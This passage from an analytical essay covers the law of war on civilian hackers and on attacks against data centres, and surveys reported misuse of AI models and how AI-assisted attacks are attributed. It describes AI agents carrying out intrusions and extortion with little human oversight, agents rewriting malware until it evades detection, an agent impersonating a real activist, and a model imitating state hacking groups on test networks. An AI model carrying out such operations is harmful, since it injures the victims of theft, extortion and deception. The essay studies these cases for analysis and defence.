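The Israeli judgment also bars the army from attacking a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if soldiers can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without too much risk to themselves or bystanders. Melzer took a similar view. He gave the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who telephones targeting information to an attacking air force. She is probably taking a direct part, but if her enemy firmly controls the district, its forces may well be able to detain her. Some of the experts thought soldiers may kill only when capture is impossible, while others denied that the law of war contains any such limit.

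The US Defense Department reads "direct part" more broadly. Its *Law of War Manual* includes acts that substantially contribute to an enemy's ability to carry on fighting, and rejects the revolving door for people who take part repeatedly. The difference matters most for those who make roadside bombs. Melzer classed assembling a bomb in a workshop as indirect participation and planting it as direct, but his experts could not agree about the bomb-maker, and the American reading makes it easier to treat him as a target. Melzer objected that broad standards of this kind would leave far too many people without protection, because most of a population helps its side to fight in some way. He is right about the danger, though his line leaves a skilled bomb-maker better protected than the teenager who carries the bomb to the road.

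The American position on cases of doubt is closer to his. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that the same manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### A chatbot, a volunteer and a programmer

Since 2022, Ukraine has drawn so many civilians into its defence that these distinctions matter in practice. *The Erosion of Distinction* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Spanish army officer Alberto Fernández Moreno, applies Melzer's tests to several of these cases.

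Suppose a resident of an occupied town sees a Russian armoured vehicle hidden in a building. She reports it through eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a government chatbot available through Telegram or Ukraine's public services portal. Officials check the report and pass it to Delta, the army's software for managing targets, and an artillery strike may follow.

Fernández Moreno considered this a clear case of direct participation. The harm and the link to the conflict are easy to show, since Melzer listed passing targeting information among his examples. Causation is harder to show because other people verify the message, choose the target and fire, so the resident does not cause the harm in one step. She takes a direct part only if her report is an integral part of a particular strike. Melzer's experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover, and who signalled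 the troops' position to the attackers. The resident's case is similar if gunners are waiting for the location, but much less so if her report is stored with other sightings that nobody acts on. If she uses the chatbot to report a suspected war crime, she does no military harm.

Even in the clearest case, she loses protection only while she prepares and sends the message. A Russian soldier who sees her holding a phone will hardly ever know what message she is sending. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) states the Red Cross's view that using a smartphone near the fighting, even apparently to photograph troops, does not by itself amount to direct participation. Armies can also draw conclusions from call records and location data. Stewart, a Red Cross adviser on new technologies, warned that people may become targets because of what their devices appear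 to reveal about them. In an occupied town, though, she is more likely to be arrested than attacked, and international law gives her no immunity from prosecution.

The IT Army of Ukraine is a looser body. It combines Ukrainian and foreign volunteers with military and intelligence personnel, who are not civilians and who handle the more complex operations. Volunteers download a ready-made kit that floods chosen websites with requests until they stop responding. Most of the targets are Russian banks, regional telecommunications companies and state-owned energy companies. Taking a bank's website offline for an afternoon does not normally meet the harm test, so Russia may not lawfully attack a volunteer for doing it.

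According to Fernández Moreno, the group has also helped drones attack Russian refineries since 2024 by disabling the refineries' security cameras. That is different because disabling the cameras is part of a specific operation that destroys something. Disabling them passes the harm test whether the refinery supplies the Russian army or only civilians, although attacking a refinery that supplies only civilians would be unlawful.

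The volunteers may not know which target they are helping to hit. In 2022 the IT Army and a group of technology companies in Lviv offered a browser puzzle game that sent about 20,000 requests to Russian sites per hour of play, without telling players which sites. Fernández Moreno concluded that Russia might lawfully strike back at volunteers who were unaware that they had become "enemy combatants". On Melzer's account, volunteers never become combatants, and anyone totally unaware of playing a part in the fighting stays protected. Most volunteers know that they are attacking Russian systems, but not that a drone is on its way. Melzer's example of the driver with the hidden bomb does not settle whether they know little enough to stay protected.

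Melzer treated making and maintaining weapons and equipment, outside specific military operations, as indirect participation in hostilities, even when someone does it continuously. A programmer who only maintains the IT Army's tools therefore remains a protected civilian, although every volunteer depends on her code. If she adapts a tool to disable a particular refinery's cameras before a planned strike, she is preparing a specific hostile act and loses protection while she does so. The enemy may also be entitled to attack her server if the group uses it for military operations, even when attacking her would be unlawful.

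Fernández Moreno argued that wars like this are changing faster than the law, and wanted states to define direct participation in a treaty. *Will the centre hold?* (2023) also warned that civilians' growing digital role is weakening the principle of distinction. Yet the existing tests give usable answers in most of these cases once the facts are known. The enemy usually cannot see who is at the keyboard, what the tool is attacking or whether a strike depends on it, and a new treaty would not provide that information.

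### Rules for civilian hackers

In October 2023, the Red Cross addressed the hackers themselves. Rodenhäuser and Vignati (2023), in *8 rules for "civilian hackers" during war*, began with a warning that hackers who take a direct part in hostilities risk attack "by bullet, missile, or cyber operation", and prosecution if the enemy captures them. The rules tell hackers to:

1. direct no cyber attacks at civilian objects;
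2. use no malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian objects alike;
3. do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians when attacking a military target;
4. leave medical and humanitarian facilities alone;
5. attack nothing that a population needs to survive, such as drinking water systems, and nothing that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam or nuclear power station;
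6. make no threats of violence to terrorise civilians;
7. incite nobody to break the law of war;
8. obey the rules even if the enemy does not.

The rule on incitement covers people who share technical details in a chat channel to help others attack civilian institutions, even if they never attack anything themselves. Rodenhäuser and Vignati also reminded states that they have a duty to restrain hackers on their territory and are responsible for hackers they instruct or control.

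For a civilian hacker, breaking the law of war and losing protection from attack are separate matters. The law does not prohibit a civilian from hacking an army's network, but doing so may make her a lawful target. Someone who briefly disrupts a hospital's website breaks a rule and could face trial, but may remain protected from attack if nobody is likely to be hurt.

Hacker groups at first responded poorly to the Red Cross's rules. PC Gamer's *Red Cross issues rules of engagement to war-focused hacker groups* reported that the IT Army told the BBC it had not decided whether to comply, while the leader of Killnet, a pro-Russian group, asked the BBC why he should listen to the Red Cross. The Record's *'War has no rules'* reported that one channel of the hacker collective Anonymous demanded that the Red Cross first explain the conduct of its Russian and Belarusian branches, which the channel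 accused of helping to abduct Ukrainian children. But two days after the rules appeared, the two largest hacker groups in the conflict, one on each side, promised to follow them, according to the BBC's *Ukraine cyber-conflict*.

It is hard to tell how much the promise meant. In 2026, Fernández Moreno still listed banks and telecommunications companies among the IT Army's usual targets. But Rodenhäuser and Vignati defined a cyber attack as an operation likely to damage, disable or destroy objects, or to hurt people. A group could argue that a website taken offline but restored the same day was not disabled in that sense.

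### When an AI company becomes a target

An AI company's staff and property are civilian, but each can lose protection under a different test. Melzer counted scientific research and weapons design as indirect participation, so an engineer who trains a model that an army later buys keeps her protection. Some of his experts doubted this, but only in extreme cases such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. He regarded everyone involved in a particular drone strike as taking a direct part, including those who analyse and pass on intelligence for it. A company engineer who runs a model during an operation to pick out that day's targets would also be taking a direct part. If the army gave her that job permanently, she would no longer be a civilian.

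A data centre becomes a lawful target, or "military objective", if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security stressed that a contract between the owner and an army is not enough, because the particular building must be in military use or going to be. A centre that trained a model for planning strikes before the war but has since returned to civilian work therefore does not qualify, though it would if it were running the model now.

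Many data centres serve armies and the public from the same building. Once military use makes the building a target, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian servers inside when judging whether an attack is excessive, though the Red Cross does. Under either view, the attacker has to consider the technicians in the building and the people outside who might be killed or injured if a service fails. Rodenhäuser and colleagues advised companies to keep military and civilian customers on separate equipment where they can.

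Iran attacked data centres in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with it on 28 February. Amazon said that drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March and that a third, in Bahrain, was damaged (Desmarais, *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, 2026). This was believed to be the first direct military attack on one of the largest US cloud providers (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. At the end of April, Amazon was still telling customers that its Emirates region could not reliably support their applications (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026). After Iranian strikes on 1 April, Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a facility that News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility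 in Bahrain* (2026) identified as Amazon's.

Iranian state television said the March strikes were an attempt "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. An attacker has to establish that role before firing. Just Security found no public evidence that any army was using the centres, and noted that the United States generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data on American soil or on its own military premises. If no army was using the centres or almost certain to do so, the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects. Iran may have had intelligence it did not publish, but if it was in doubt, it had to presume the centres were civilian.

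NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reported that on 31 March Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir and other American companies as targets. The law of war does not allow anyone to target a company as a whole. An attacker has to justify each building and each person separately, and a sales office does not become a military objective just because the firm's chips are in an army's servers. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggested that Iran gained from hitting American technology firms because they drive the US stock market, but economic harm, such as a fall in share prices, is not in itself a military advantage.

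### Outside armed conflict

All these rules apply only in an armed conflict. Riots and isolated acts of violence do not amount to one, and Melzer held that even organised violence that falls short of armed conflict is a matter for law enforcement, whether the perpetrators look like terrorists, pirates or gangsters. Violence during a war is also a matter for law enforcement if it has no link to the fighting.

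Most people who misuse AI systems are therefore criminal suspects, and the question of whether they are combatants does not arise. Someone who uses a chatbot to write ransomware in peacetime has not lost a civilian's protection from military attack, because no military was entitled to attack her in the first place. Calling her a combatant would wrongly imply both that the state may kill her without first trying to arrest her and that she has a soldier's immunity from prosecution.

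The principle of judging people by their acts instead of their appearance or affiliations also applies to AI misuse. A forum's members may share tools and opinions, but only some of them attack anyone, and investigators need evidence of what each person did. Melzer's distinction between direct and indirect participation applies less well, because he defined direct participation narrowly to reflect the fact that people who take part directly can be killed without trial. Criminal law can reach further. A person who knowingly sells malware to a gang may be guilty of helping it, even though making the same tool in a war would usually leave her protected from attack.

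## Who misuses AI systems, and how far they resemble irregular fighters

Most public knowledge about who misuses AI systems comes from the companies that run them, which mostly write about unusual cases. The fullest account from 2026 is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers misuse of its Claude models that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warned that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. The report has forty pages on influence operations and four on fraud, but these page counts are a poor guide to how common each is. News stories such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeat Anthropic's findings without independently confirming them.

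A provider also sees only part of what its users do. It can keep records of how people use a hosted model, which runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model that people download and run themselves. OpenAI explained in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers also use ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes several AI models at different stages of their work. Providers' reports therefore cannot show what share of misusers are criminals, activists or fighters, but they are better evidence of how particular groups organise themselves.

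### From lone operators to crowds

Some misusers work alone. One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in favour of the Awami League, a party out of power since an uprising in 2024. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work. Others work alone for money. According to CyberInsider, Google's threat researchers found that one attacker had built and launched a large operation to steal login credentials in less than six hours.

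Others are businesses with staff and customers. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas on these apps talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio paid real people to make the video calls, which the personas could not do. Anthropic also traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that took whichever political side its customers paid for.

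Fourth-generation theory barely covers such firms, though Hammes came close when he wrote about private military companies. He feared that a weak country could hire one to make its war look like business, and he asked how anyone could hold a country accountable for what its contractors did. Customers of a propaganda firm are similarly harder to hold accountable for the work it does for them.

Armed groups mostly use AI for propaganda and recruitment. Small Wars Journal's *Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare* (2026), by the US Army physician Matthew Turner, describes their other uses as largely "aspirational". In one exception, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell test-fired it, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong.

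The least organised misuse comes from crowds of people who have only a tool in common, such as the users who had the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Such a crowd can do a great deal of harm without a leader or a plan.

### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several clusters of Claude users whom it suspected of being affiliates. Each cluster had its own tools and methods, but all followed the same course from collecting credentials to extortion.

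One French-speaking affiliate collected leaked credentials in bulk and sold stolen payment-card records through an online shop with a web address that imitated the French national police's. In one of the most serious thefts, the attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did nearly all the work. The attackers often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

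Another affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The same person had broken into both companies and extorted them. If the claim is true, each company dealt with the same person as both a helpful researcher and a blackmailer.

Anthropic concluded from the affiliates' similar approaches and objectives that they were all part of one operation. That may be right, but criminals copy methods that work, just as Hammes thought the Iraqi insurgents did, and similarity does not show whether anyone gave orders or shared the proceeds. People with no connection to the collective also have a reason to use its famous name, because victims are more likely to pay an extortionist they expect to carry out the threat.

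### The hacktivist with stolen keys

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political purpose) used Claude against European political parties, news media, think tanks and the software companies that served them. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys, the codes that let a program use an AI model and bill an account. The keys' owners therefore paid for the attacks, and the hacktivist's activity was mixed in with theirs.

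Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14 of them. The stolen material included records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' application records, some of them from minors. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this material with tens of millions of entries from other breaches and built a search engine for it. Visitors to a set of anonymous sites could then search by name for people linked to one political movement.

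This person resembles the "super-empowered individual" in Hammes's account of fifth-generation warfare, but Hammes had a smallpox attack in mind, and the harm here was the exposure of people's identities. Anthropic also did not report that the person made any demands. Publishing the names of a movement's supporters may frighten them into leaving it, and so puts pressure on ordinary members and donors more than on anyone who decides policy.

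### Faked recordings in Sudan

Only the Sudanese case took place in a war. In April 2023, fighting broke out between the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that began as a militia serving the state. From October of that year, according to Small Wars Journal, a source associated with the RSF released AI-generated recordings, passed off as leaks, of the deposed president, Omar al-Bashir, criticising the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. In March 2024, a fake recording of Burhan ordering a mass killing of civilians drew more than 230,000 views, and several Sudanese politicians shared it. A fake picture of a bombed university building went viral the next month.

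Turner wrote that the Bashir recordings led a number of the former president's supporters to abandon the army, but he gave no figures, and people in a civil war have many other reasons to change sides. Only 28.7% of people in the country had internet access at the start of 2024, but online fakes could still reach people who were offline. Independent news media had largely collapsed, and both sides designed their stories to spread by word of mouth. People who only hear about a recording cannot examine it for signs of forgery.

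The army's side used AI too. A group that supported it circulated fabricated statements attributed to tribal leaders in Darfur. The army also falsely claimed that the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, was dead and that every recording of him was AI-generated. After the RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025 and massacred civilians there, AI-generated videos of atrocities in the city spread widely, and Turner thought the army was probably using such material. These fakes make it easier for the RSF to dismiss genuine evidence of what it did.

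The origin of some material remains uncertain, including a recording of the American ambassador faked in April 2023, for which Turner suspected Islamist networks. In Sudan, the state and its non-state enemy have used the same tools for much the same purposes, so a forger's use of AI is weak evidence of which side they are on.

### The cases beside a fourth-generation network

The table below sets the three cases against the features of fourth-generation networks that Lind and Hammes stressed.

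| Feature | Fourth-generation network | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Hacktivist | RSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | An ideology, a religion or a shared enemy | Money | Hostility to a political movement, but only one person | Victory in the civil war |
| Political aim | To change the minds of the enemy's decision makers | None reported | To expose the movement's supporters | To win power and support at home and abroad |
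| Command | Loose, sometimes with hidden leaders or state backers | Unclear | None needed | A general commands the force |
| Dependence on a population | High, for shelter, recruits and support | Low | Low | Rules people in the areas it holds, often by terror |
| Use of the opponent's infrastructure | Airliners, roads, television | Victims' computer systems and AI accounts | Targets' websites and strangers' AI accounts | Public social media |
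| Visibility | Fighters hide, but want publicity for attacks | Operators hide, but threaten to publish what they stole | The person hid and the data was public | Open about fighting, but not about faking |
| Victims | Soldiers, officials and civilians | Companies and their customers | Party members, donors, students and readers | People whose voices it faked, and the public |

Of the three, the RSF is the closest to war and the least like a leaderless network. The hacktivist had a cause but acted without a network. The affiliates may have been part of a network that served no cause.

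A better match is a group of Claude users whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. At least four of them worked for media outlets belonging to the movement's political front. Their accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but they used the same AI agent, whose stored files contained approved sources, banned words and the movement's founding doctrine. They had the agent impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, and they compiled profiles of people inside Iran. Anthropic thought the work was probably centrally directed, because a committee approved some of it, but could not tell how much control the committee had.

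These files partly served the purpose that Louis Beam expected of leaflets and newspapers in a leaderless movement. Unlike a leaflet, which a follower had to read and decide to act on, an instruction in a shared file can shape everything the agent produces, even if the person using the agent has never read the file. Anthropic noticed the same arrangement in several influence operations, and pointed out that the people producing the content did not need to know one another.

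The MEK existed long before it had an AI agent, so this case does not show that AI can create a network. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) found no precedent for AI enabling a kind of cooperation between groups that was not feasible without it.

The affiliates and the hacktivist also differ from insurgents in what they need from other people. Hammes thought the way to defeat an insurgency was still to give the population security and decent government, and he cited a recommended ratio of one security officer to every 50 citizens. Such a programme would not deprive an extortionist of anything, because these attackers need stolen credentials and access to AI, and they can buy both from sellers who do not have to sympathise with them. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Google reported that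 underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials had more than doubled in 2026.

### What the motive types miss

Hammes's types of motive fit some of the cases. The ShinyHunters affiliates are opportunistic, although Hammes expected such groups to claim a religious or national cause, and Anthropic reported no such claim. The hacktivist is ideological, but Hammes expected ideological groups to accept no limits, and nothing in this case suggests that the hacktivist accepted none. The RSF is at best a hybrid. It presents itself as a pro-democracy force while fighting for power, and it began as an instrument of the state, an origin his types do not cover.

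They work less well for people who produce political material for hire. The French agency rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anyone judging motive from the articles would have assumed they came from rival ideologues, but a single company produced them for paying customers. An operator in Kenya had Claude write posts in batches of fifty that praised a minister or attacked the opposition, and used the same template to promote retail brands. Hammes could learn something about an armed group from what it said it was fighting for. AI makes it easy to write convincingly for any cause, so the content is now weaker evidence of what its author wants.

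Hammes's types also leave out people who act for gratification. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate may have no interest in money, power or advancing a belief. Hammes was classifying armed groups, so he had no reason to include such people, but they are among those who misuse AI.

### Money, peace and ordinary requests

Hammes wrote in *The Sling and the Stone* (2004) that fourth-generation warfare "seeks to change the enemy's political position", but fraud does not have this aim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of investment scammers that often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. The scam did not depend on changing any government's position. Most misuse is probably either fraud or for private gratification, although the cases that AI providers choose to publish cannot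 prove this.

Most misuse also happens outside war, where no one can be a combatant. Even in Sudan's war, faking a recording does not make someone a fighter, because propagandists who do not fight remain civilians under Melzer's test.

The line between ordinary and abusive use of the same general-purpose tool does blur. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a freelance Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for any role-playing companion, and no single conversation revealed how the studio was deceiving its customers or making money from them.

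In biology, the same experiment can help to make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic described five cases of research that might support biological weapons, but did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Some of them may not know what their work is for. Thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science, but the programme's ultimate aim was to make weapons. Anthropic also observed that users who talk openly about causing harm are often unsophisticated, so the most dangerous people may be those whose requests look normal.

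Soldiers can apply Melzer's test of evident purpose because the purpose of laying a mine or firing from a window is usually clear. A request to translate a message or fix a piece of code often has no evident purpose, and the step that makes it abusive may come later, on another company's system. An AI provider may therefore know exactly who its customer is, which soldiers in irregular wars struggle to establish, and still not know whether the request is harmful.

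### Greater reach, and crime mixed with politics

People who misuse AI most resemble irregular fighters in what they can do in small groups. Anthropic said that the hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a growing shift from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents.

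*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) concludes from the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that attackers mostly use AI to speed up their existing work and rarely for novel attacks. It also records the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by an AI model, in July 2026. Anthropic agreed that none of the hacking operations it described depended on an entirely new technique. AI could still greatly increase attackers' reach without new techniques. The Nigerians who moved the world oil price in 2006 used ordinary hostage-taking, and a familiar kind of break-in does far more damage when one person can attempt it against dozens of companies at once.

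Publishing more text does not guarantee influence, however, and fourth-generation warfare works only if it changes someone's mind. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. Not every gain by a small group comes from AI, either. Kempkey and colleagues noted that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and judged that what had spread from conflict zones so far was human skill.

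According to the *4th Generation Warfare Handbook*, crime and war mixed before the rise of the modern state. Crime and politics mix in a similar way in AI misuse. Hammes mostly found the mixture inside a single organisation, but in AI misuse it often happens through trade. A political hacker can use the same kind of stolen access as a thief, and a party's supporters can buy fake news sites from a company that would sell the same service to their opponents.

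People can also help an operation without knowing it, as Hammes's American churchgoers could. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that a covert Russian campaign hired people in Latin America to do research for a fake institute. OpenAI believed they had done the work in good faith, without knowing who employed them. Much of what the institute published was their original research, produced without AI.

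## How investigators trace an AI-assisted attack to its author

Investigators usually work backwards from a computer attack. They look for the machine that sent the commands, then the account that controlled it, the person who used the account, and finally any state, company or gang that person was working for. They can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, they may trace an attack to a server in Malaysia without finding the attacker in Spain who used it, or learn the attacker's name without learning who pays them.

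*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how security companies and government agencies trace attacks, and divides the work into three layers. The technical layer deals with how the intrusion worked, the operational layer with what kind of attacker could have prepared it, and the strategic layer with who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows with each layer. For example, investigators can use a log file to find out which program ran on a computer, but seldom why anyone wanted to run it.

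### From a username to an army unit

In 2014 the security company CrowdStrike published an investigation that followed most of these steps. One of its researchers, Nathaniel Hartley, noticed that someone with the username "cpyy" was involved in a series of coordinated break-ins. Registration data connected the username to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then found blogs and an online photo album with a folder named "office", containing pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. The pictures led him to an address in Shanghai, the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army.

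Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, although staff at two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas. Rid and Buchanan explained why one man's photo album could matter so much. If jets bomb a building in Syria, the Syrians can recognise them as Israeli from the aircraft type and flight path, without knowing who the pilots are. Hackers have no markings, so investigators may have to find an individual before they can find the organisation. Soldiers in irregular war also face opponents without uniforms, but they have to decide what to do about the person in front of them, whereas investigators mainly want to know whom that person works for.

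A link between a person and an employer still does not prove that the employer ordered a particular break-in. Investigators often need evidence from outside the network to prove that. In the late 1990s intruders took data from the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a campaign that American officials called Moonlight Maze. Military intelligence staff combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources, and also checked overhead pictures of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable confidence, which few private companies could have done.

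### What the clues are worth, and what AI does to them

Attackers often reuse servers and web addresses because new ones take time and money to set up, which lets investigators connect one break-in to another. A rented server is especially useful because the rental company may have registration records, whereas a hijacked computer leads only to its unsuspecting owner. AI makes new servers and addresses quicker and cheaper to set up. For example, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic found among its users had automated much of the work of choosing and registering web addresses and setting up the servers behind them.

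Shared code can be strong evidence if few people have it. Researchers were reasonably sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important components that were not widely available. Other code is so common among hackers that finding it proves very little. The Russian group also weakened this clue by using AI agents to rewrite its malware when a security product detected it, until the product no longer detected it. Investigators may therefore fail to match copies from two victims even if both came from the same group.

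Working hours can suggest where an attacker lives. When the United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, prosecutors showed that the officers' control system was active during business hours in Shanghai and idle at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan noted that such patterns are easy to fake. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, predicted that AI would make them even weaker evidence, since an agent can work around the clock and may have no information about its operator to reveal. But in the operations Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and looked through the stolen data, and they may do so at regular hours.

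Language can also mislead investigators. In 2014 Kaspersky studied a spying operation that used servers around the world, mostly outside Spanish-speaking countries. Its researchers found Spanish settings on the developers' computers and slang that they thought a non-native speaker was unlikely to use. The attackers could have planted both. Today a language model can write the ransom note, and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) warns that it can hide a human author's style. The company that runs the model may still see what the operator typed. Anthropic could tell that one of the Russian group's operators spoke Russian, but a victim who saw only the model's text might never learn this.

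The choice of target suggests a motive. Stolen card numbers point to criminals, and stolen military plans to an intelligence agency. When malware called Gauss turned up in Lebanese banks in 2012, observers suspected that its operators were looking for Hezbollah's money. This reasoning works best when few people are capable of the attack. If a lone hacktivist can break into a ministry, knowing that a foreign government would also have wanted its files rules out far fewer suspects.

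An attacker's own mistakes are often the best evidence. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a request for technical help, which included an email address with his real name. Hector Monsegur, a leading member of Anonymous, once forgot to switch on the software that hid his location before he logged in to a chat system that the FBI was watching. Attackers who use AI still make such mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his server and several access codes, and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network.

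### When skill stops pointing to a state

Investigators used to rule out most suspects by how difficult an attack was. Stuxnet exploited four or five flaws unknown to the makers of the software it targeted. The attackers also needed detailed information about the machinery in a heavily guarded plant, and probably some of the same centrifuges to test it on. Rid and Buchanan thought no non-state actor, and few governments, could have managed the testing, let alone the attack.

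In September 2026 Anthropic told investigators that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It cited the reach that AI had given the hacktivist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and a state espionage operator. The warning applies to skills that a model can supply. A model cannot supply rare equipment, such as a centrifuge, or inside knowledge, so these are still signs of a state, or at least of someone who works for one.

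Anthropic still made an attribution, citing the Russian group's language, methods and targets, which included Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones. It said the attribution was consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian foreign intelligence.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to classify what the users were doing, so the sample was neither complete nor random. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score added together the threat the user posed, how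 much the model had contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that a user's technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. After they removed skill from the score to avoid counting it twice, the correlation between the two was 0.28, which means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user tried had a correlation of 0.27 with the score and accounts for about 7%.

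The score measures how concerned Anthropic should be about an account, not who the user is. The study did not test whether skill separates states from individuals, so the weak link between skill and concern does not rule that out.

In one of its cases, a suspected state-sponsored group, whose campaign Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16 per account, but several low-risk accounts used more, so counting techniques would not have identified the most dangerous user in the data. The group stood out because it had built software that let the AI carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated was working this way.

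### The same clue before and after AI

Investigators can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to calculate how much weaker a clue becomes when more people can produce it. They start with the odds of one explanation against another and multiply them by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

Suppose that only a state or a lone attacker could be responsible, and that before anyone looks at the tools the odds are 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of a state. Suppose also that investigators find an advanced toolkit in 90% of state attacks and 10% of lone attacks. All these numbers are invented. If the toolkit turns up, then:

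odds of a state = 1/4 × 0.90/0.10 = 2.25, or a probability of about 69%

In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, states carried out 20 and lone attackers 80. The toolkit appears in 18 of the state attacks and 8 of the others, so a state is behind 18 of the 26 attacks that involve it.

Now suppose that AI allows 60% of lone attackers to use such a toolkit:

odds of a state = 1/4 × 0.90/0.60 = 0.375, or a probability of about 27%

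States are behaving as before, but their 18 attacks are now mixed in with 48 by lone attackers. Finding the toolkit still makes a state somewhat more likely than it was at the start, but a lone attacker is now more likely than a state. If AI also brings in more lone attackers, the starting odds of a state fall too. With starting odds of 1 to 9, finding the same toolkit means only a 14% chance that a state was responsible.

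Investigators normally have several clues, but they can multiply the odds for each one only if it adds something that the others do not already imply. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, had a single AI model imitate five well-known state hacking groups on test networks. In the ten runs where the model succeeded, 55 to 80% of the techniques it used appeared in the public profile of the group it was imitating. These figures only compare lists of techniques, many of which several groups share, and a real investigation would also look at servers, victims and the attacker's mistakes. But an attacker can leave many matching clues with a single instruction to an agent to behave like a particular group. An investigator who treats those clues as independent will become more confident with each one, and may blame the wrong state.

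Investigators can also make errors by letting prejudice affect the starting odds. Rid and Buchanan imagined Saudi investigators discovering that a few local Shia activists had carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence did not support this.

Rid and Buchanan also warned that mathematical formality can hide a lack of insight. Nobody has measured how often lone attackers use advanced toolkits, and a real list of suspects would include criminal gangs. The example shows which way AI shifts the conclusion, but it would be a mistake to put such numbers into an indictment. How sure anyone needs to be about who was responsible also depends on how they intend to respond.

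### Provider logs, open weights and stolen keys

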